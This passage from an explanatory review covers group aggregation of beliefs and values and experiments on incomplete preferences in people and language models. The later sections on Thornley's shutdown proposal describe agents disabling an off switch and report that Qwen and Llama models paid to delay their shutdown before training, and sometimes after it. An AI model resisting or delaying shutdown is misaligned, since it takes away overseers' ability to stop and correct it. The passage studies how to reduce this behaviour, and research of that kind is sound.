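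Competition among bookmakers would also protect them. A rival could offer both tickets at 79 cents, another at 78, and so on until the two prices added up to $1. Buying tickets at 50 cents each amounts to using the pot. Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a related result in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive market, consumers whose preferences change over time, and who may be wrong about their own future behaviour, never make a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with.

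In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) describes a consumer who has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. A trader with no rivals can leave her with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92 units through two swaps that she accepts. If traders compete, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1 again. But even with competition, a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units trades her way to 3, 2 and 1, which is worse by her standards on each of the three days.

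### Why the group can't be an ordinary maximiser

In Savage's system, an agent has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world produced it. A committee that respects its members' bets can't be an agent of this kind. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, assumed that a group forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to make Pareto-optimal decisions. They proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member.

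In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved an impossibility theorem within Savage's system. The argument is short for two members, and Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a version that uses lotteries. Suppose Alice and Bob have different beliefs, and their utility functions are neither the same nor exact opposites, even after rescaling. Let p_A(s), p_B(s) and p(s) be the probabilities that Alice, Bob and the group give to state s, and let all three utility functions equal 0 at some chosen outcome.

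1. If the group is indifferent whenever both members are, Harsanyi's argument applies to whole plans. The group's value for a plan is a times Alice's expected utility plus b times Bob's, for some fixed a and b.
2. If a plan gives the same outcome in every state, beliefs don't matter. So the group's utility function is u = a·u_A + b·u_B.
3. If a plan gives outcome x in state s and the zero outcome in every other state, then p(s)u(x) = a·p_A(s)u_A(x) + b·p_B(s)u_B(x).
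4. Substituting step 2 into step 3 gives a[p(s) − p_A(s)]u_A(x) + b[p(s) − p_B(s)]u_B(x) = 0 for every x.
5. Neither utility function is a multiple of the other, so both terms must be zero. If a and b were both non-zero, the group's beliefs would match Alice's and also Bob's, but theirs differ. One member therefore has no weight.

The group must follow one member's beliefs, and either that member's tastes or their exact reverse. Requiring the group to respect unanimous strict preferences rules out the reversed tastes. If the group must also side with one member whenever the other is indifferent, even dictatorship fails, because the group would ignore the second member's preference whenever the dictator is indifferent.

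The cake robot illustrates the conflict, since no fixed weights lead it to make the bet that both members prefer.

In larger groups, the theorem needs stronger assumptions about how much the members differ. Giving up expected utility doesn't help much either. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) considers a wide class of preferences, including those of agents with several priors. If the members' tastes vary enough, the group can respect unanimity and have preferences in this class only if every member maximises expected utility and all members share the same beliefs.

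### Utility that depends on the state

Weight-shifting policies escape the theorem because they drop the assumption that utility is the same in every state. Economists already do this for individuals, since money may be worth less to someone who is about to die. The group's utility for x in state s can then be

a·p_A(s)u_A(x) + b·p_B(s)u_B(x).

This is the Critch-Russell rule, which multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what happened. Mongin confirms that the paradox disappears if utility can depend on the state without restriction.

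The drawback is that the group no longer has definite beliefs. With equal starting weights, the robot values outcomes at 0.45u_A + 0.05u_B if the cake is red and 0.05u_A + 0.45u_B if it is green. Its choices are consistent with giving red a probability of 0.5 and having a utility of 0.9u_A + 0.1u_B when the cake is red. They are equally consistent with giving red a probability of 0.9 and having a utility of about 0.5u_A + 0.06u_B in that case, with a correspondingly larger utility function for green.

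Mongin thinks this gives up too much of the ordinary theory. He also tries a method that recovers an agent's probabilities by asking how it would choose if it held certain other beliefs. If the group must respect unanimity in these imagined choices too, it again has to follow one member's beliefs across any states in which the members' tastes differ enough, though it may not have to where they don't. In one of his examples, two holidaymakers want different activities in good weather but are indifferent among them all in bad weather.

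The single agent in Critch and Russell's Mixture Lemma has definite probabilities, but only because its states specify whose world it is in, and its utility function depends on whose world that is. The impossibility theorem therefore shows that the committee can't have both one opinion about the cake and one fixed set of tastes, but it doesn't show that anyone can exploit the committee.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

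Some writers would rather give up the requirement to respect every unanimous preference. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Half of them expect the bridge to end the old way of life and welcome that, while the other half love the old way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin calls their agreement spurious and argues that it gives an outside body no reason to fund the bridge, because the two groups' reasons for wanting it contradict each other.

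Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, which is fatal. Each prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. With equal weights, their utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so a group that maximizes the total would call off the duel regardless of its beliefs about the winner.

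To fix this, they require the group to follow unanimous indifference only between options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its probabilities must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. The second result is surprising, because the condition doesn't mention the group's beliefs. But suppose every member gives some event a probability of 1/2. Then they are all indifferent between getting x if it happens and y if it doesn't, and the same option with x and y swapped. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2. The proof extends this to other events.

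Even shared beliefs can mislead a group. In an example that Mongin uses, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, and neither sees the other's ball. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people draw white. Each thinks there is a 90% chance that the other's ball wasn't white, so each gives a probability of only 10% to an even number of white draws. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that both balls were white, which makes the number even. Under the weaker condition, the group would adopt the 10%. If the two people told each other their opinions, they would correct the mistake themselves.

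Spurious agreement is also hard to identify in practice. If a person's utility can depend on the state, their choices don't reveal their probabilities, any more than the cake robot's do. A judge who sees only choices can't tell whether two people agree for opposite reasons. Anyone who thinks beliefs are only a way of describing choices may therefore prefer to respect every unanimous preference.

### Would the bet look good under any shared belief?

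In 2014 Gilboa, Schmeidler and Larry Samuelson proposed a test called no-betting Pareto dominance. A trade passes if everyone involved prefers it and there is some single set of probabilities under which none of them would expect to lose. These probabilities don't have to be anyone's actual beliefs. The duel fails because the two utilities add up to −4 whoever wins, so under any shared belief at least one man expects to lose. The cake bet also fails, because the utilities add up to 30 either way, while an even split gives 40.

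Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, objects that the test allows shared beliefs to contradict what everybody already agrees on. In one example, Alice and Bob bet on the filling of a pillow that costs $90. If it is goose down, they split the price and resell the pillow for $150. Otherwise, the loser pays for the pillow and gives the winner $10.

| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice gains | Bob gains |
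|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 0.1 | 0.1 | $30 | $30 |
| Feather | 0.1 | 0.8 | −$100 | $10 |
| Polyester | 0.8 | 0.1 | $10 | −$100 |

Each expects to gain $1. The bet passes the original test, because both would also expect to gain if they gave goose down a probability of 0.7, feather 0.2 and polyester 0.1. But they agree that the probability of goose down is 0.1. Under any shared belief that keeps this figure, their expected gains add up to 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75. Qu's stricter test requires the shared belief to keep the probabilities they agree on, so it rejects the bet.

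### Compromise beliefs and new evidence

Averaging its members' beliefs can cause problems for a group when it learns something. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) changes the duel so that the second gentleman may have a better weapon, which would guarantee that he wins. He also no longer minds dying, so his utility is 0 if he loses. The first gentleman gives the better weapon a probability of 0.1, and the second gives it 0.7. Both then learn that there is no such weapon. The table shows two ways for the group to combine their beliefs. In both, the group's utility is the average of theirs.

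| | Chance that the first man wins, before and after the news | Value of the duel, before and after the news |
|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85, then 0.94 | 0.10, then 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15, then 0.50 | 0.85, then 0.50 |
| Group, ordinary average | 0.50, then 0.72 | −0.75, then −0.19 |
| Group, geometric average | 0.50, then 0.80 | −0.74, then 0.01 |

Taking the ordinary average of the members' beliefs breaks the standard rule for updating. Before learning whether there is a better weapon, the group gives a probability of 0.5 to the first man being stronger and 0.1 to the second man being stronger and there being no better weapon. If it learns that there is no better weapon, it should raise the first man's chance to 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, but averaging the members' new beliefs gives only 0.72. A trader can exploit this if the group values each dollar equally. He sells the group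 a ticket for 83 cents that pays $1 if the first man would win, and refunds the price if there is a better weapon. If there isn't, he buys the ticket back for 72 cents.

The geometric average avoids this. For each state, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ruling out a state doesn't change the ratios between the others, so the group gets the same answer whether it combines beliefs before or after the news.

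Dietrich proves that, with three or more states, a group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average if it meets these conditions:

- it always maximises expected utility
- it updates in the standard way on news that everyone receives
- it respects unanimous indifference whenever the members share all their beliefs
- its preferences change only slightly when the members' preferences change slightly

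Another way to repair the ordinary average is to shift members' weights according to how well each predicted the news. The first gentleman gave the news a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so the Critch-Russell rule would change their equal weights to 0.75 and 0.25. The average is then 0.75 × 0.944 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83, as the standard rule requires. Dietrich's theorem excludes this solution because the theorem lets the group's view depend only on its members' current views, and the shifting weights depend on their past predictions. If an overconfident member with positive weight gives a state zero probability, the geometric average forces the whole group to do the same. With shifting weights, that member instead loses all influence if the state occurs.

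Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that one theorem shouldn't settle both what a group values and what it believes, because the first question is ethical and the second is about evidence. To separate them, they use events whose probabilities almost everyone agrees on. People may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but if their beliefs are spread smoothly, they will nearly agree that a distant decimal digit has a 10% chance of being 0, and the agreement gets closer for digits further to the right. If the group respects unanimous preferences only in the limit of such cases, its utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, but its beliefs can be anything.

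A second theorem uses options with only two possible outcomes, where all the members agree on which outcome is better. If everyone maximises expected utility and the group respects unanimous preferences between these options, the group's beliefs must be a weighted average of the members' beliefs, but its utility function is unrestricted. A committee could therefore adopt the first condition to settle its tastes and choose its beliefs by some other method, such as deferring to whoever has the best evidence.

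### Members who bargain for themselves

Alice and Bob can reply that they did not ask for an outside judge. Both prefer the cake bet to an even split, so they would choose a robot that honours the bet over one that averages their beliefs. If they had to use the averaging robot, they could each take half the cake and agree privately that the loser of the bet will give their half to the winner.

The critics don't deny this. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the gentlemen's agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Mongin likewise distinguishes what people may decide for themselves from what an observer should prefer on their behalf. His main example in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* is an insurer who consults a panel of experts before selling a new policy. The insurer wants to know what is likely to happen, and has no reason to let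 the experts bet against each other with the company's money. The case for honouring bets is much stronger when the stakes belong to the people who disagree.

The members should still ask why they disagree. As Mongin notes, Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities can't end up with different ones if each knows the other's current probabilities, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The members' reply therefore works best for disagreements that remain after they have openly shared their opinions.

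### Who makes the loser pay?

If the cake is red, Bob owes Alice $40 and would like to leave the committee. His earlier confidence in the bet gives him no reason to pay once he has lost. Laibson points out that contracts binding a person's later self work only if no third party undoes them. The same is true of this bet, since anyone who can help Bob escape the debt can charge him up to $40.

The members could hand over their stakes in advance, but they may not be able to deposit everything they want to bet. Suppose each can deposit only $20 and could walk away with the other $30. The largest bet they can enforce leaves Alice with $70 if the cake is red and $30 if it is green, and Bob with the reverse. With that bet in place, each will still pay up to about 79 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the cake is their favoured colour. A bookmaker who charges 75 cents in advance can sell a ticket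 to each of them, collecting $1.50 and paying out $1.

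## What do tests on people and AI systems show about incomplete preferences?

An ordinary choice experiment, in which people must pick one of two options, can't reveal a preferential gap. To look for one, experimenters mainly use the small-improvement test, let people decline to choose, or let people hand the choice to a random device, sometimes for a fee.

Each method can make complete preferences look incomplete. Someone who ignores a small improvement may not have noticed it, and someone who declines to choose may be saving effort. Someone who asks for a coin toss may want known odds. Suppose a person wins by naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. Tossing a coin to pick the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the mix, so a person with complete preferences might pay for the toss.

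### People who may decline to answer

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, showed more than 1,300 people pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. People could report a preference, indifference or not knowing which they preferred. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the answers, and paid people according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never faced. A guess could distort the estimate, so people had a reason to say they didn't know when they were unsure.

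In the main sample, 39% of people reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who reported gaps did so in only about 7% of their comparisons. They took longest over the questions they couldn't answer, so they probably weren't skipping them to save time.

The same people also made the comparisons without the option to skip or report indifference. They violated transitivity far more often this way, and gaps in their preferences and indifference could explain about a third of those violations. About 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions. Nielsen and Rigotti think many of these reversals reflect gaps that people don't notice or don't report. This is supported by the fact that people reversed most often on the questions that others were most likely to skip. But some reversals could be mistakes, so the 95% figure is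 much less secure than the 39% figure.

The experiment also compared the two sources of gaps in the economic models: several utility functions, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, or several sets of probabilities, as in Bewley's model. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The share hardly changed when the researchers replaced the dictionary with an event of known probability. Most gaps for these gambles therefore seem to come from unsettled tastes, in this case attitudes to risk. When the gambles were more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people reported a gap.

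Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found signs of incomplete preferences in about half of their participants. Their first experiment tested models that combine complete preferences with a weak form of independence, under which mixing each of two options with the same sure result doesn't change which one a person prefers. About half the participants made choices that don't fit these models. Those participants might have had incomplete preferences, or complete preferences that violate independence, so a second experiment distinguished between the two explanations. In that experiment, the choices of about half the participants fitted a more general version of Bewley's model, and Cettolin and Riedl ruled out choice mistakes and intransitive indifference (the coffee drinker's problem) as explanations.

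*Difficult Decisions* sets bounds on what people with complete preferences could choose under a very wide range of theories. When people's choices didn't fit expected utility, those choices usually fell outside these bounds too. Those people also tended to randomise deliberately.

### Training an agent not to care when it stops

Thornley's shutdown proposal would deliberately create gaps in an agent's preferences. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent would have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

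Indifference between early and late shutdown would not be enough to keep an agent from disabling its off switch. If the agent is indifferent between earning $10 before an early shutdown and $20 before a late one, an extra dollar for the late one gives it a reason to disable the switch. Most preferential gaps also disappear if one option improves enough, but the gaps between early and late shutdown must persist however large the improvement.

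An agent's actions usually change the chances of an early or late shutdown. Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, an agent with these gaps compares such actions by adding up the utilities it expects at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. The table applies this rule to an agent whose utility is its earnings.

| Action | Earnings with early shutdown | Earnings with late shutdown | Chance of late shutdown | Expected earnings | Sum over both lengths |
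|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $10 | $20 | 10% | $11 | $30 |
| Pay $1 to disable it | $9 | $19 | 90% | $18 | $28 |

An agent that maximises expected earnings will disable the switch, while Thornley's agent will leave it alone. Cullen, Garland and colleagues explain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) that Thornley's agent behaves as if it were certain it couldn't affect when it stops. Wentworth worried that an agent that plans far ahead might lose this attitude through trammelling.

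To produce the gaps, researchers put an agent in the same environment many times and reduce its reward for repeating a length. They also stop it from remembering which lengths it chose before. In a maze where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect at that length, removes the advantage longer lives would have from offering more coins.

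Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. On the second run, repeating the first length multiplies the reward by 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 0.9^(−0.5) ≈ 1.05. An agent with a memory would switch, but one without a memory does best by choosing each length with probability 0.5 on every run. If it collects all the coins it can, its expected total reward over two runs is about 2.001, compared with 1.949 if it always chooses the same length.

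### Mazes and language models

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried the method on simple agents, training them to navigate a single maze. Cullen and colleagues extended it to neural networks, using 976 mazes for training and 200 for testing. In one maze, the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets a third move and can reach a coin worth 4.

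The researchers scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, which is 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that it collects, given the length it chose. On the test mazes, agents trained with one algorithm scored 0.75 for neutrality and those trained with another scored 0.77. Both groups scored about 0.75 for usefulness, which was 11% and 18% higher than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The researchers hadn't expected this improvement, and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

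A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training prompt offered a good and a bad option for each of two lifespans. Before training, Qwen chose the longer lifespan with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. After training, these probabilities were 0.487 and 0.502 on new kinds of task, and both models still almost always avoided the bad options. Both scored above 0.99 on neutrality, so they must have chosen between the lifespans with nearly even odds on almost every prompt, not just on average.

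These results count as preference gaps only under the researchers' definition, which says that an agent lacks a preference when it chooses at random. An indifferent agent would also choose at random. But the trained models reliably chose the better of two options of the same length, and stayed close to an even split between lengths across tasks with different rewards, which points to gaps rather than indifference.

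In a harder test, the models could give something up to delay shutdown, as in the table above. Their training had not included choices of this kind.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

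The models would almost never pay if they always gave their most likely answer, but language models often pick answers at random according to their probabilities. A model that pays with probability 0.3 on each of ten independent occasions has a 97% chance of paying at least once. Thornley's theory requires that a model never pay. Training moved both models closer to that target but left them well short of it.

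Control prompts tested whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen favoured delaying shutdown when this improved its score at every length, and was close to indifferent when delay had no effect on its score. Llama often refused to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. It seems to have learned partly to avoid affecting shutdown at all, which is safer but less useful.

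### The price of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the usefulness score doesn't count the coins an agent loses by choosing a shorter life. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life, or press a button and collect two in a longer one. A neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 1.5 coins, but still gets a perfect usefulness score. If the longer life offered a hundred coins, the agent would still press the button only half the time. Thorstad compares this to reasoning that you will be richer if you don't pay your taxes, whether or not you go to jail, while ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

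Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but point out that a coin-maximising agent would prefer the longer life. The neutral agent collects fewer coins because of the same behaviour that keeps it from disabling the switch. Thornley argues that agents of this kind can still be useful in uncertain environments, and the researchers plan to test this. Thorstad doubts that preventing shutdown resistance is worth a loss of usefulness, because the existing evidence of such resistance doesn't come from situations where an agent's actions would be catastrophic.

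Thornley intends the gaps as a safeguard in case an agent learns the wrong goals. This helps only if developers can instil the gaps more reliably than good goals. Thornley expects that they can, because the length of a trajectory is simple and easy to observe. But nobody has yet compared how well the two kinds of training carry over to new situations. The gaps also don't prevent an agent from creating other agents that lack them. In a discussion of the later paper, Thornley acknowledges this but argues that exact copies would have the same gaps, and that the original agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing.

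### Do larger language models have complete preferences?

*Utility Engineering* reports that larger language models have more complete and more transitive preferences, which seems to imply that developers would be working against a trend. The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility function with random noise to the answers.

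The paper measured completeness by how confidently a model chose, averaged over many comparisons. Larger models were more decisive and consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The chance that a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. The paper cautions that the greater decisiveness could still reflect random arrangements rather than coherent preferences.

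This measure can't distinguish preference gaps from indifference. If a model settles every gap by a fixed habit, the measure can't distinguish gaps from firm preferences either. For example, the pizza committee would score as perfectly confident if it always answered "pepperoni" when it had to name a topping.

Some of the paper's experiments varied amounts, such as the number of lives saved in different countries. Varying amounts could in principle reveal gaps, but the researchers used the data to fit exchange rates on a single scale and didn't test for them.

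The results are very different when models can give other answers. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These answers made up 48% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. The researchers also forced the models to choose in detailed dilemmas. For one large model, the correlation between its stated ranking of the values and its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when it could decline the abstract comparisons. This suggests that its forced answers to those comparisons had mixed firm preferences with arbitrary ones. But "Depends" doesn't always mean that a model's preferences are incomplete, because the model may need more details or may have learned to sound cautious on moral questions.

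Models can also fail to recognise gaps in preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can work out what follows from a given list of preferences. When the list left two bundles of goods incomparable, two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. The listed preferences were not the models' own, but the result is a reason not to rely on models to report gaps in their own preferences.

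### The small-improvement test applied to models

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to a proper test. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote three successively better and three successively worse versions of each, and compared each of the seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes. They argue that a coherent model should never choose an outcome less often after the outcome improves.

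Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of ladder comparisons met this standard, with a range from 10% to 80%. Larger models didn't consistently do better. The three sizes of GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, scored 25%, 54% and 41% with reasoning off, and 58%, 74% and 59% with reasoning on.

Ajayi and colleagues interpret the failures as incoherence, which is right if a model reliably becomes less likely to choose an outcome because that outcome has improved. But the score isn't a good measure of gaps. A model that settles a gap by choosing at random at each step will usually fail, because its seven rates will vary around 50%, while one that always chooses the unrelated outcome will pass, because its rate will be zero at every step.

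The results for Claude Opus 4.6 look more like gaps. It put the steps of a ladder in the right order about 98% of the time, so it recognised the improvements. Yet on average, the improvements barely changed how often it chose the ladder's outcome over an unrelated one. An agent with gaps would behave this way, but the average would also barely change if the model strongly favoured one side in most comparisons, since a small improvement wouldn't change those choices. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking at pairs that the model found close.

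Researchers have also tested whether a model's ranking guides anything besides its answers to such questions. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also found orderly rankings in seven models, with fitted utilities that predicted 94% of new choices. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, translation or other work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers directly urged the models to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work and the judges could tell.

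Results also vary when researchers infer preferences from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities and its decision, then work out how bad the possible outcomes would have to be to justify that decision. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), they found only moderate coherence.

### Is there a committee inside the model?

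In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that a model's inconsistent choices come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. They repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model's choices reflect one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise around any single ranking could explain.

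The researchers then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, chosen at random. This can produce cycles. For example, if one of the three members who voted on the dean's contracts is chosen at random to decide each time, the committee picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. In many cases, several rankings predicted the answers better than one. On the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

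These rankings shouldn't be treated as members with different values. OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five rankings for city populations, which have a correct order, so some rankings must reflect confused knowledge. Chawla and colleagues say they are describing behaviour and make no claim about mechanisms inside the models. Choosing a ranking at random also isn't a veto rule, since one ranking decides each time.

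Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when such parts would benefit from combining in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They model each part as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They prove that combining can't make every part strictly better off if there are only two outcomes, or if the group takes an ordinary weighted average of the probabilities. With three or more outcomes, a weighted geometric average can make every part strictly better off.

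For example, suppose one part gives three outcomes probabilities of 79%, 20% and 1%, and another gives them 79%, 1% and 20%. Their geometric average is about 90%, 5% and 5%, which favours the outcome they both like. Each part's average utility is −0.55 if outcomes follow its own probabilities. It rises to −0.53 under the geometric average and falls to −0.84 under the ordinary average, which is 79%, 10.5% and 10.5%.

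These results are theoretical and don't show that neural networks contain such parts. Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to language models, arguing that drawing out a benevolent persona creates an antagonistic counterpart. They claim that drawing out this counterpart and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than reinforcing the benevolent persona alone. Their argument depends on the model's behaviour fitting their mathematics.

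None of these experiments on people or AI systems tested the coherence argument itself. That would require finding or training a system with stable gaps in its preferences, offering it sequences of trades such as the single-souring pump, and checking whether it loses anything. The system would then need further training to see whether those losses close the gaps. The experiments also didn't identify separate parts of a network that bargain with each other.
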